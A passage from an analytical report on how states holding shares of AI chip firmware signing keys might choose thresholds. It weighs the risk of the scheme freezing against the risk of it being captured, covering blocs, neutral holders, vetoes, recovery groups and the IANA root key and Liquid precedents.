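An error in a, the chance of losing a share to the attacker, matters more. The table below gives the best threshold for 11 holders among those that are at least a majority, still with a 2% yearly loss rate:

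| How many times worse a capture is | a = 2% | a = 10% | a = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

If shares are hard to steal, a simple majority is best regardless of how the group weighs the two failures, at least within this range. The last column describes an attacker that steals nearly a third of the shares it targets. For that case the formula gives thresholds such as 10-of-11, which would probably freeze within the decade. No value of k gives a good result here, so the group should protect its shares better or find more holders.

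Some governments will not want to weigh capture against a freeze, because they consider capture intolerable. They can instead set a maximum probability for each. For example, if the ten-year limits are 0.1% for capture and 5% for a freeze, only 6-of-11 and 7-of-11 meet both.

### Add holders to reduce both risks

More holders can reduce both risks, as long as the newcomers are as reliable as the rest and fail independently. Using the same loss rate and the 10% chance of theft:

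| Rule | Chance of freeze | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| 6-of-11 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 7-of-13 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Going from 5 holders to 11 makes a freeze about six times less likely and a capture almost 30 times less likely. Going from 11 to 13 brings a much smaller gain, which the group would have to weigh against having two more governments in every negotiation.

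Adding holders in pairs is better than adding one at a time. A twelfth holder raises the smallest majority to seven, but six losses still freeze the scheme, and there are now 12 holders who could be lost instead of 11. The chance of a freeze rises from 0.7% to 1.3%, while the chance of capture falls from 0.03% to 0.005%. A thirteenth holder lowers the chance of a freeze to 0.4%.

### What wallet designs add

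A group can combine keys in ways other than a k-of-n rule, such as requiring one particular holder plus any two others. Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, compared every possible way to combine up to five wallet keys and used a search algorithm for larger numbers. Three keys allow 18 possible designs.

In Eyal's model, a key is safe if only the owner has it, lost if nobody does, leaked if both the owner and the attacker do, and stolen if only the attacker does. The wallet fails if the owner can't sign or the attacker can. The model gives both failures equal weight.

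With two identical keys, it is often best to use only one. If either key can sign, the owner can lose one and still sign, but an attacker needs to obtain only one of the two. Requiring both keys makes an attack harder, but losing one locks the owner out. Eyal shows that a second key helps only if the chances of loss and leakage differ by more than the chance of theft.

With three keys, 2-of-3 is best when loss and leakage are about equally likely. Eyal also gave each of the three keys a 10% chance of failing in some way over the period and varied the kind of failure. The differences are large:

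| How each key can fail | Best rule | Chance that the wallet fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% loss | 1-of-3 | 0.1% |
| 10% leak | 3-of-3 | 0.1% |
| 5% loss and 5% leak | 2-of-3 | 1.45% |
| 10% theft | 2-of-3 | 2.8% |

The group can set k as low as possible if the only danger is loss, and as high as possible if the only danger is leakage. Theft is the worst kind of failure because the owner loses the share and the attacker gains it. Backing up each chip key share in a second location helps even after a theft. The attacker still has the stolen share, but the holder can still sign, so the theft does no more harm than a leak.

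When four keys are identical, theft is possible, and the chances of loss and leakage are small and similar, the best design accepts one chosen key with any one of the others, or the other three together. This is better than both 2-of-4 and 3-of-4. It is the same as giving the chosen key two votes and the others one each, and requiring three votes out of five. The extra vote makes the total odd, which allows an exact majority. Eyal finds that when theft is the only danger, adding a fourth key to three, or a sixth to five, brings no improvement.

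Four states could copy this design, but they would have to agree on which of them gets two votes, and losing that state would remove two votes at once. Inviting a fifth state is probably easier.

Eyal also tested keys that differ from each other, and often found them better than identical ones. Replacing one of the three keys that have a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of leakage with a key that can leak but never gets lost reduces the chance of failure from 1.45% to 1.22%. The best rule then requires that key and either of the others. If the replacement can get lost but never leaks, the chance of failure is also 1.22%, but the best rule lets that key sign alone. Rival states would be unlikely to accept either rule, because the first gives one of them a veto and the second gives one of them complete control.

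The number of keys can matter more than the quality of each. With a 1% chance of theft per key, a set of seven keys that each have a 3% chance of loss fails about ten times less often than a set of three keys that each have a 1% chance of loss. This supports inviting states that are somewhat less stable than the founders, provided their failures are independent. Eyal's model assumes that all failures are independent, and Eyal leaves correlated failures, such as two employees defecting together, for later work. Two allied governments leaving a treaty in the same week would also break this assumption.

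## Adjust the threshold for blocs that leave together

In January 2025, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the 15-member West African organisation ECOWAS together (United Nations University, 2026). If each member independently had a 2% chance of leaving per year, three or more would leave in the same year about once in 330 years. At the 0.05% a year estimated earlier for ordinary memberships, this would happen about once in 18 million years. The three military governments had all come to power in coups and announced their exit jointly, so in effect they made one decision.

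Chip key holders could form similar blocs, sets of holders that are likely to leave, be cut off or act together. A war can pull in every member of an alliance, and one set of sanctions can stop several partners from signing, just as sanctions removed about a dozen Linux maintainers at once. One exit can also provoke another. In February 2019, Russia suspended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles a day after the United States announced its own suspension. The 2% planning rate is based on an estimate of treaty exits that left out such responses, so it gives little information about how often two holders leave together.

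Alpos and Cachin (2020), in *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, point out that a rule which only counts participants assumes that they fail independently and with equal probability. Joint exits can also threaten the organisation itself. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that one departure is seldom cause for alarm, but that several in a short time, or the loss of a key member, make the organisation more likely to die.

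### Failures with a common cause

Engineers call an event that disables several parts at once a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include such events in a calculation is the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) credits the model to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety equipment. The model attributes a fraction β of each part's failure rate to events that disable the whole group, and the rest to failures of that part alone. For well-designed equipment, β is typically 1% to 10%, the range assumed earlier for a holder's backups. It is higher where the parts share an environment, a design or a maintenance crew.

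Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of loss per year and β is 10%. Each year, a holder then has a 1.8% chance of dropping out alone, and all holders have a 0.2% chance of dropping out together. Over ten years, the chance of a joint loss is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or 2.0%. If no joint loss happens, the formula for independent losses applies, with 1.8% in place of 2%. For 6-of-11, it gives a 0.45% chance of a freeze, so the total chance of a freeze is 2.0% + 98.0% × 0.45%, or about 2.4%.

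| Rule | Freeze within ten years, independent losses | Freeze within ten years, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| 6-of-11 | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 7-of-13 | 0.4% | 2.2% |

With a common cause, going from 5 holders to 11 reduces the risk by a factor of only a little more than two, instead of about six. Neither adding holders nor lowering k can bring the risk below 2.0%, because even a 1-of-n rule needs one remaining holder.

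States fail from shared causes far more often than well-designed equipment does. Of the ten great-power collapses since 1900, the First World War caused three and the Second World War caused four. The other three each involved a single power.

The beta-factor model allows only joint failures that bring down all nine powers, but neither war did that. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses alpha factors instead. Each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events that disable a given number of parts. For the five great-power events, the alpha factors are 60% for one power, 20% for three and 20% for four. Five events are too few to plan with, and the four losses of the Second World War did not all overlap, because France had a government in Paris again before Japan surrendered.

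Even a good estimate of how often any two holders fail together would not be enough to set the threshold. Lagos and Ávila compared several models that agree exactly on this figure for every pair of parts. With β at 20%, the first failure in a 30-part system disabled 1.2 parts on average in one model and 6 in another. A group of states can do better by listing the blocs it fears might leave together and checking, for each one, whether the remaining holders could still meet the threshold.

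### Why no threshold works for two blocs alone

Suppose the holders form two blocs of m members each, so that n = 2m, and the group wants two things:

- If one bloc leaves, the other can still sign. Only m holders remain, so k can be at most m.
- Neither bloc can sign without the other. Each has m signatures, so k must be at least m + 1.

With two equal blocs of m key holders, no threshold can both let one bloc sign after the other leaves and prevent either from signing alone while both remain. The first requires a threshold of at most m, and the second requires at least m + 1. With two blocs of four, for example, a 5-of-8 threshold makes signing impossible as soon as one bloc leaves. A 4-of-8 threshold lets either bloc change the rules without the other while both are still participating, and the two can sign conflicting versions.

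The blocs don't need to be equal. If one has seven members and the other four, signing can continue after the smaller bloc leaves only if k is at most seven, which lets the larger bloc sign alone at any time.

A more complex voting rule doesn't help either. Any rule that still works after bloc A leaves must accept the signatures of bloc B alone. The chip checks only signatures, so it would also accept them if A were still present and objecting. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* (Smith and Stiglic, 2018) uses a general form of this limit, taken from Hirt and Maurer. It requires that no two of the coalitions a scheme is meant to withstand together include every participant. A scheme meant to withstand either of two blocs that make up the whole group breaks that condition.

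To escape the limit, the chips would need other information, such as evidence that a bloc has been silent for a long time. (A threshold that falls after a silence has its own danger, because both sides of a split might then form a quorum.)

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor to the same specification, and that the device could lock down whenever the two processors disagree. They think this would work best with only two blocs. Signing keys are different because they are useful only as long as their holders keep signing, whereas a finished processor keeps working after its maker leaves the agreement.

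### Add neutral holders

If c holders belong to neither bloc and the threshold is k = m + j, a bloc needs signatures from j of these neutral holders to control the chips. After the other bloc leaves, m + c holders remain, which is c − j more than the threshold. Raising j by one therefore means a bloc needs one more neutral signature to take control, but it also leaves one fewer spare holder after an exit.

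For example, 11 holders might consist of three neutrals and two blocs of four. With k = 7, a bloc has to win over all three neutrals. But if the other bloc leaves, all seven remaining holders have to sign every update. Each has a 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, chance of lasting another ten years, so the chance that all seven last is 0.817⁷, or 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of a freeze.

With k = 6, one of the seven can drop out. The chance that exactly one does is 7 × 0.817⁶ × 0.183, or 38%. Together with the 24% chance that nobody does, that leaves a 38% chance of a freeze. In return, a bloc needs only two neutrals to sign. The table extends the calculation to other groups:

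| Bloc + bloc + neutrals | k | Neutrals a bloc must win over | Freeze within ten years of a bloc's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 + 3 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 12% |
| 4 + 4 + 3 | 6 | 2 of 3 | 38% |
| 4 + 4 + 3 | 7 | 3 of 3 | 76% |
| 4 + 4 + 5 | 7 | 3 of 5 | 22% |
| 4 + 4 + 7 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 13% |
| 2 + 2 + 3 | 4 | 2 of 3 | 23% |

The 5-of-11 rule in the first row holds up best when a bloc leaves, but it requires less than a majority, so each bloc could sign its own version with the help of a different neutral key holder.

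These figures assume that every holder outside the departing bloc is still present when the bloc leaves. If it leaves after five years without replacements, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the other seven holders has already gone, in which case a 7-of-11 scheme would freeze as soon as the bloc left. A 6-of-11 scheme would freeze only if at least two of the seven had gone, which has a 14% chance.

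The possibility that a bloc leaves can add more to the risk of a freeze than all the independent losses do. If there is a 10% chance that one bloc leaves at the start of the decade, the ten-year risk of a freeze under 6-of-11 rises from 0.7% to about 4.4% (90% × 0.7% + 10% × 38%). Under 7-of-11, it rises from 3.6% to about 11%.

Adding neutrals reduces both risks, but a group may struggle to find seven states that both blocs trust. Giving each bloc fewer seats is easier. With two seats per bloc and three neutrals, a 4-of-7 rule still requires a bloc to persuade two neutrals. The chance of a freeze after an exit falls from 38% to 23%, because only four holders have to remain available instead of six. However, the three neutrals could sign with the help of just one bloc member, rather than the three they would need under 6-of-11.

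### Whether the neutrals stay neutral

Neutral states can take sides, and sometimes several do so in the same crisis. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Finland joined NATO in 2023, and Sweden joined in 2024 after about two centuries outside military alliances. A scheme that chose these three as neutral key holders in 2021 would have had a different balance between blocs by 2024.

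A state that leaves can also put pressure on those that stay through secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned country. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it threatened to sanction foreign companies that kept doing business with Iran. The European Union forbade its companies to comply, but large ones such as the oil company Total pulled out of Iran anyway. A departing bloc could likewise threaten neutral key holders that sign firmware with its rivals. A legal exemption for signing would protect those key holders only until the departing states repealed it.

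A bloc might pressure neutrals to sign with it or to stop signing with the other side. Suppose each of the three neutrals has a 20% chance of giving in, independently of the others. With k = 7, a bloc that wants their signatures needs all three to give in, which has a 0.8% chance. But if that bloc leaves and wants to freeze the scheme, it needs only one of them to refuse to sign, which has a 49% chance. With k = 6, it needs two neutrals for either purpose, which has about a 10% chance.

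If a single threat works on all three neutrals or on none, all these figures become 20%, and the choice between 6 and 7 makes no difference. Three small states that all rely on one power's banks are more like one holder than three, so the group should look for neutrals that depend on different countries for trade, defence and chips.

In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) propose giving each participant in a computer network its own probability of failure, lower for a long-standing contractual partner and higher for a member from an enemy state. They add that these probabilities may change with geopolitics. For chip keys, that means recalculating the threshold k whenever an alliance shifts, while enough key holders remain to change it.

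### Vetoes for major states

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to use their leverage to negotiate a veto, because a state without one could face rules written against it. For example, the rules might force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear mechanism for keeping the rules neutral. A bloc of smaller states could share a veto by acting as a single approver.

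They also describe two features that could make a majority vote easier to accept. If chips fall back to a baseline ruleset, an outvoted state can refuse the new firmware and still use its chips for some purposes. But major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. The firmware could also contain rules about future rules, such as a ban on disadvantaging particular states, but such a ban is hard to define precisely enough for a chip to enforce.

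The argument gives states a reason to ask for vetoes, but each veto is also a single point of failure, because a lost key blocks an update just as an objection would. If three of the 11 holders in a 6-of-11 scheme have vetoes, every update needs all three of their keys. If each holder has a 2% chance of being lost each year, the chance that at least one of the three is gone after ten years is 1 − 0.817³, or 45%, compared with a 0.7% chance of a freeze without vetoes. The risk is 18% with one veto and 64% with five. Lowering k does not reduce it, because the veto holders must sign at any k.

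The United Nations Security Council did not count a permanent member's absence as a veto when the Soviet Union boycotted its meetings from January to August 1950 over who should hold China's seat. The Council was therefore able to authorise the defence of South Korea during the boycott.

A chip could try to do the same by accepting any k signatures unless a veto holder had signed an objection. But a chip owner who wanted the update could keep the objection from reaching the chip, just as owners can block a command to stop. So a veto that works only when its holder acts is much harder to build into a chip than one that also works when its holder vanishes.

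A state can split its veto into three keys, kept in separate vaults, so that any two can give its consent. It could then still consent after a fire destroyed one vault, but a coup or a decision to leave would affect all three keys. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie expect that if states divide their votes among several representatives, governments will force those representatives to vote together.

A supermajority rule avoids this dependence on particular states, but it lets the others overrule any one of them. Being overruled matters least when outvoted states keep a useful baseline. If the major states refuse to accept being overruled, the group should grant as few vetoes as it can, since going from two vetoes to one cuts the ten-year risk from 33% to 18%.

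### Require signatures from each group

Cryptographers worked on shared control between rival states during the Cold War. Gustavus Simmons, of the American weapons laboratory Sandia, described what he called compartmented schemes, which set a separate threshold for each group of participants. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) gives the example of a treaty that requires two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team to approve an action. Additional Russians cannot make up for a missing American.

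Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* stresses that when a treaty requires both sides' consent, neither side can substitute for the other, though each may decide how its own team gives consent. This rule suits actions such as enabling a weapon, where doing nothing is safer if one side is missing. It works badly for expiring firmware, because if either team leaves, nobody can sign, and the chips may lock down.

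Simmons's definition also allows a rule that needs only some of the groups. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing (2019)* explains how to build such a rule from Shamir's method. One curve divides the secret into a share for each group, and another curve divides each group's share among its members. If key holders produce separate signatures, the chip can instead count the signatures from each group.

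In the 4 + 4 + 3 example, a valid signature could require the consent of any two of the three groups, with a bloc consenting when three of its four members sign and the neutrals consenting when two of the three sign. Neither bloc could sign alone, but if one left, the other could still sign with the neutrals. Two rival versions could both be valid only if somebody signed both, because any two valid combinations have at least one group in common, and any two majorities of the same group share a member.

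After one bloc leaves, the remaining bloc has an 84% chance of still having three members in ten years, and the neutrals have a 91% chance of still having two. Multiplying these gives a 77% chance that the scheme still works and a 23% chance that it freezes.

| Rule for 4 + 4 + 3 | Freeze within ten years if no bloc leaves | Freeze within ten years if a bloc leaves at the start | Signers one bloc needs without the other |
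|---|---|---|---|
| Any 6 of 11 | 0.7% | 38% | 4 from the bloc and 2 neutrals |
| Two of the three groups | 4.7% | 23% | 3 from the bloc and 2 neutrals |
| All three groups | 35% | Certain | Cannot sign |

The two-group rule does better after a bloc leaves because it needs only five signatures, though a bloc still needs two neutrals to agree. It does worse when no bloc leaves, since it cannot combine leftover members of different groups. If two members of each bloc and all three neutrals remain, for example, seven holders are present, but only the neutrals can consent as a group. On these figures, the two-group rule has the lower overall risk of a freeze if the chance that a bloc leaves early is above about 21%, and 6-of-11 has the lower risk if it is below that.

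Such rules add little technical overhead. Alpos and Cachin let users write them as thresholds inside thresholds, so a short formula can describe a 16-member scheme with 792 different quorums. In their tests with up to 40 computers, checking these formulas caused no significant slowdown. Treating participants differently can also reduce the risk of losing data. Frank and colleagues calculated that, in a network of seven computers where three were more reliable than the rest, requiring every quorum to include a reliable one cut that risk from 0.02% to 0.006%.

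The group rule is politically harder to adopt, because the holders have to agree on who belongs to which bloc and write the answer into the firmware. If a neutral later joins one side's alliance, the chip still counts it as neutral until a quorum signs a correction. If two of the three neutrals join the same alliance, that bloc can give both its own consent and the neutrals', which is enough to control every chip. The same two defections would also give it control under 6-of-11, but all four of its original members would have to sign, while the group rule requires only three.

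## Add recovery shares and dormant backup holders

After a bloc of four leaves a 6-of-11 scheme, the remaining holders have a 38% chance of a freeze within ten years. Lowering the threshold would reduce that risk but make it easier for the other bloc to take control. The group can instead leave the normal rule alone and prepare extra shares that nobody uses until something goes wrong. There are three ways to do this:

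| Arrangement | Who can activate it | What a thief could gain in the meantime | How misuse would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copy of one holder's share | That holder alone | One of the k shares | With a multisignature, a signature the holder did not make; with a threshold signature, perhaps nothing |
| Recovery group that can rebuild the key | A set number of its members, usually with whoever guards the backup | The whole key, with enough recovery shares and the backup | Broken seals, missing cards or an unplanned meeting |
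| Dormant backup holders | A set number of them, after a stated event | Nothing while the trigger works, and full control if it fires early | A signature from the backup holders when the event has not happened |

### Spare copies of one share

Every holder needs a backup, because a state without one has up to a 5% chance a year of losing its share for good, compared with about 0.5% for a state that has one. When the other risks in the planning table are included, going without a backup raises a state's total chance of dropping out from 2% a year to 6.5%. If none of the 11 holders had a backup, a 6-of-11 scheme would have a 47% chance of a freeze within ten years, compared with 0.7% if they all had one.

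A spare copy also gives an attacker another chance to steal a share. The capture figures so far assume that an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining a given share over ten years. If each holder keeps a second copy in a vault that is just as easy to rob, the chance of obtaining a given share rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the chance of capture rises from 0.03% to 0.9%.

A state can avoid most of this increase by splitting its share among three vaults, as it might split a veto, so that any two can restore it. A thief then has to rob at least two vaults, which has a 2.8% chance of happening if each vault has a 10% chance of being robbed. Spares don't help when a bloc leaves, because the departing states take theirs with them, so the group also needs shares held by parties outside the bloc.

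### How recovery of the internet's root key works

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let a computer check that nobody has altered the answer. These signatures all lead back to one key, the root key signing key (KSK). Software around the world that checks the signatures contains the public half of this key. IANA, the part of the internet organisation ICANN that coordinates names and addresses, looks after the private half.

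IANA keeps the private key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Each site has two modules, so if one fails, there is a backup on site and two more at the other site. Each site also has its own seven "crypto officers", who come from separate outside organisations. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module.

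Another seven people, the recovery key share holders, take no part in normal signing. Each has a smart card with one share of a second key, which decrypts the backups of the KSK. It takes five of the seven cards to rebuild that key. IANA has the backups but cannot decrypt them without the recovery holders, who have no copies themselves.

An attacker would need more than five cards to misuse the recovery route. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), since replaced by newer editions, also requires a ceremony administrator, a witness and one of two people who can open the safe to reach the encrypted backup. IANA designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a full set of colluders is below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. Requiring only five of the seven recovery holders would miss this target, because the chance that at least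 five are dishonest is about six in a million. Also requiring one of the two people who can open the safe lowers the chance to 0.6 in a million.

The crypto officers add much less protection. The chance that at least three of seven are dishonest is 0.4%, so most of the protection in normal use comes from people who work for the operator or ICANN. Each officer's activation card stays in a deposit box inside the operator's safe, and the officer takes home only the metal key to the box. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy. This means a forgotten PIN can't cause the loss of the root key, but the guards, logs and cameras have to stop anyone who might drill open three boxes.

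Kim Davies, the head of IANA, questioned the value of the recovery group in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). The backups are in the same buildings as the modules, and few disasters would destroy all four modules but leave the backups intact, though a fault in the modules' software might. Davies considered storing the backups elsewhere or opening a third site, which would give attackers another target. Four years later, IANA still required the backups to be in the same safe as the module.

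IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) treats the loss or theft of the KSK as a high-level incident, and the unavailability of crypto officers or recovery holders as a medium-level one, like a ceremony that cannot take place on time. If their absence delays the work, IANA switches to its disaster procedures, which aim to restore essential operations within 48 hours.

If the KSK itself is lost, IANA has 48 hours to publish a new one by the best means available. Network operators then get at least 30 days to install it. IANA would discover the loss no later than its next attempt to use the key, when the existing signatures would still last at least 33 days, leaving about one day to spare.

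Chip key holders could keep a similar stock of signatures, but once the old quorum was gone, chips could not switch to a new key as network operators could.

### Deaths, retirements and closed borders

One of the recovery holders, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. IANA had no emergency contact for him and found his relatives through interviews they gave to the press. They did not know where his card was, because he had properly kept its location secret. They eventually concluded that it was probably in a New York bank, although he had lived in San Francisco. After months of probate, they flew to New York, and the bank drilled open his deposit box. The card was inside, still in its sealed bag from 2010.

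The other six holders were enough to recover the key, since the written threshold is five (Davies said four at the workshop). IANA pursued the card because issuing a new set would have meant bringing all seven holders together, which the pandemic made impractical. During the discussion, internet pioneer Steve Crocker suggested that each holder encrypt a note saying where their card is, so that several people together could read it.

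Davies also said that IANA had not seen the recovery holders since 2010, so their cards had gone 11 years without a test. Under its *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA now expects them to send evidence of custody every year and to bring the card to a site every five years for testing or replacement. A holder who retires hands over the card at a last ceremony. The yearly evidence covers the card and its bag, so it would not reveal a failed chip inside the card.

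These checks matter because IANA has to repair the recovery group before it needs the group to decrypt a backup. If three of the seven cards are lost, the remaining four cannot decrypt one. IANA can then issue new shares only while at least one module still works. The policy calls for a procedure even for the loss of more than four cards.

Crocker thought ICANN should base its thresholds on estimates of collusion and absence, and noted that it had over a decade of data on absence. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held one of the 21 positions since 2010. Nineteen people left in about 16 years, which is nearly 6% of holders a year. The rate was about 7% for crypto officers and under 4% for recovery holders, who have less to do. Kaminsky's departure was the only one after which IANA had to look for a card.

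Without replacements, all three groups would have lost their quorum. None of the original crypto officers remain at the Virginia site, and one remains at the California site. Three of the seven original recovery holders are still serving, and that group would have fallen below its quorum of five in 2024. IANA also has 12 vetted candidates, who save time when someone leaves and hold no keys for a thief to steal.

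The pandemic kept many holders away at once. Normally, no signature made with the KSK may expire more than 180 days in the future. On 7 April 2020, IANA changed its policy so that, in a disaster, it could make signatures further in advance and store them until they came within the limit. Doing so requires the consent of the company that runs the other root signing key, and approval from the executives of both organisations. Later that month, one ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. Several crypto officers sent their box keys to IANA's staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched online.

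Chip key holders could prepare for a war or an epidemic by signing several extensions of the current firmware in advance. A stolen recovery share helps an attacker sign anything, but a stolen extension can only prolong rules that the holders have already approved. The holders would still have to guard the extensions against a member that wanted to avoid stricter rules.

George Michaelson, a serving crypto officer, fears that visa problems could have a similar effect. In *A response to “Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report”* (Michaelson, 2025), he warned that routinely using the pandemic's smaller quorum would reduce trust in the process. He asked ICANN to consider a site outside the United States, such as Geneva or Singapore. Only one of the 14 crypto officers is listed under the United States, so if the others could not enter the country, neither site could assemble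 three officers.

### Keys that work only after an event

Liquid, a network for transferring bitcoin between exchanges and traders, has dormant backup holders. In 2020, its members ran 15 servers that held the keys to the network's bitcoin, and at least 11 had to sign to move it. If too many servers failed, any two of three emergency keys could release each deposit once its timer ran out. The timer lasted 2,015 blocks on the Bitcoin ledger, or about two weeks. Working servers were supposed to move each deposit before then, which started a new timer.

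In June 2020, the developer James Prestwich noticed that the timers on about 870 bitcoin, then worth around $8 million, had run out. Nobody took the coins, but for more than an hour anyone with two emergency keys could have taken them, even though the network was working normally. The press reported that Blockstream, the company behind Liquid, controlled those keys.

If each key has a 10% chance of being stolen, an attacker has about a one in 100 million chance of obtaining 11 of 15 keys, but a 2.8% chance of obtaining two of three. Liquid's protection against capture therefore depended almost entirely on the timers. These measured the age of each deposit, which is a poor sign of whether the servers have failed, so late housekeeping had the same effect as losing the whole group. A chip that admitted backup holders once its firmware reached a certain age could have the same problem. Reliable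 proof that the main holders are gone is much harder to obtain than the firmware's age.

Simmons, who designed the treaty schemes with separate thresholds for each side, also described "prepositioned" schemes, which use an activating number instead of the timer. The holders receive their shares in advance, but even all of them together cannot recover the secret until they receive that number.

In the earlier example of Shamir's method on a 13-hour clock, the three shares rebuild the number 7. Suppose the real key is 3. The activating number is then 3 − 7 = −4, which is 9 on this clock. Holders who combine their shares early get only the 7, and the key could still be any number from 0 to 12. Once they receive the 9, they can compute 7 + 9 = 16, which is 3 on the clock, the real key.

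A military command can keep the activating number at headquarters, but rival states have no headquarters they all trust. They could instead split the number among the main holders, with a lower threshold than the one for signing, such as 3-of-11. A thief with enough recovery shares would then also need pieces of the number from three main holders. Even if a bloc had left, at least three main holders would very probably remain when the group needed its recovery shares.

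### Back up a key that is rarely used

Recovery shares may sit unused for a decade. *How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for cryptocurrency exchanges, which may use the keys to most of their reserves only once a year. Custodians who keep shares online are exposed to hackers, but if they keep them offline, the owner gets little evidence that the shares still exist, and updating them is awkward.

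Their solution gives each custodian an online server and an offline device, and a thief needs both to obtain the custodian's share. Glaeser (2024), in *Practical Cryptography for Blockchains*, describes an earlier version in detail. The owner divides the key with Shamir's method, adds a secret number called a mask to each share, and sends only the sum to the custodian's server. In the clock example, the second holder's share was 4. With a mask of 11, the server would store 4 + 11 = 15, which wraps around to 2, and someone who stole the 2 would not learn the share.

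The owner and the offline device can each calculate the mask, so the owner does not have to send it. The device creates a private key, d, once and publishes the public key gᵈ. The owner's key being backed up, s, has the public key gˢ. The owner raises gᵈ to the power s, and the device raises gˢ to the power d. Both get gᵈˢ, which a further function turns into the mask. The device can therefore stay off while owners make new backups, and it needs the same small amount of storage however many keys the custodian protects.

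To sign, the device makes one partial signature with the mask, and the server makes another with the masked share. Removing the device's partial signature from the server's leaves the one that the unmasked share would have produced. Enough of these resulting partial signatures combine into an ordinary signature.

The servers can also refresh the shares without the offline devices by adding shares of zero. In the clock example, adding 3, 6 and 9 changes the shares from 12, 4 and 9 to 2, 10 and 5. The new shares are on the line 7 + 8x, so they still give the secret 7, but an old share can't be combined with a new one to recover it. The second custodian's server adds 6 to its stored 2 and keeps 8.

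The owner can ask for what Glaeser calls a proof of remembrance, in which the server and the device each prove that they still have their secret numbers without revealing them. A custodian that has deleted its data cannot reuse an old proof. The proof is better evidence than a photograph of a sealed card because it tests the stored number itself.

An attacker has to break into both the server and the device of enough custodians between two refreshes, so breaking into every server is not enough. Garg and colleagues report that, under a 67-of-100 rule, making a backup takes ten seconds and a recovery takes less than two milliseconds of computation. In practice, reaching 67 offline devices would take most of the recovery time, which Glaeser sees as a chance to check that the request is genuine.

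Some of these features suit chip keys less well. The signatures look normal so that thieves cannot identify owners with valuable keys, but the main holders therefore could not tell from a signature that someone had used the backup. The design produces BLS signatures, whose parts are easy to combine, and the chips would have to be able to check them. A large quantum computer could forge BLS signatures, and Petrie and Aarne prefer quantum-resistant ones.

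### The cost of a second way in

An attacker can capture a scheme with a recovery group through either the main holders or the recovery holders. If the two risks are independent:

Total chance of capture = 1 − (1 − main) × (1 − recovery)

The main 6-of-11 group in the earlier example has a 0.03% chance of capture over ten years if each share has a 10% chance of being stolen. A 3-of-5 recovery group with equally exposed shares has a 0.86% chance. The chance that at least one of the two groups is captured is 0.89%, about 30 times the risk without the recovery group. With a 5-of-7 recovery group instead, that chance is 0.05%.

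A freeze now requires both groups to lose their quorum, so those two chances multiply. At a 2% yearly loss rate and without replacements, the results are:

| Scheme | Freeze within ten years | Capture within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6-of-11 alone | 0.74% | 0.03% |
| 6-of-11, or 3-of-5 recovery holders | 0.03% | 0.89% |
| 6-of-11, or 5-of-7 recovery holders | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 6-of-11, or 5-of-7 recovery holders with any 3 main holders | 0.09% | 0.03% |
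| All 18 in one group, 9-of-18 | 0.04% | 0.002% |

The 3-of-5 recovery group is not worth adding at these rates. It reduces total expected harm only if a capture is less harmful than a freeze, a premise few governments would accept. The case for it would be stronger if recovery shares were much harder to steal than ordinary ones. If each recovery share had about a 3% chance of theft, the recovery group would add as much capture risk as the main group already has.

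The 5-of-7 recovery group is worth adding if a capture is less than about 37 times as bad as a freeze. If the recovery holders also need any three main holders, as in the divided activating number, that limit rises to about 400 times. This requirement removes most of the added capture risk and hardly affects the chance of a freeze, because the main group almost never has fewer than three holders left.

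The last row shows that if the seven extra holders are willing to sign routine updates and are as reliable as the rest, putting all 18 in one group gives lower risks of both freeze and capture than adding a separate recovery group. Two separate halves could sign rival versions under 9-of-18, but so could a main quorum and an independent recovery quorum. A separate recovery group makes sense for bodies that could guard a card but would not want to review firmware every three months, or that the major states would not accept as regular signers.

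All these figures depend on the two groups failing independently, so the recovery holders should not use the same signing devices as the main group.

### Who could hold the shares if a bloc leaves

A recovery group has to pass the same test as the main group. To survive a bloc's exit, a 5-of-7 or 3-of-5 group can give each bloc at most two shares. The next table assumes that a bloc of four leaves the 6-of-11 scheme at the start of the decade and takes its recovery shares with it. The recovery holders are separate bodies from the main holders and can act without them.

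| Recovery group | Shares held by bloc + bloc + others | Freeze within ten years of the exit | Outside recovery holders a bloc must win over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 38% | |
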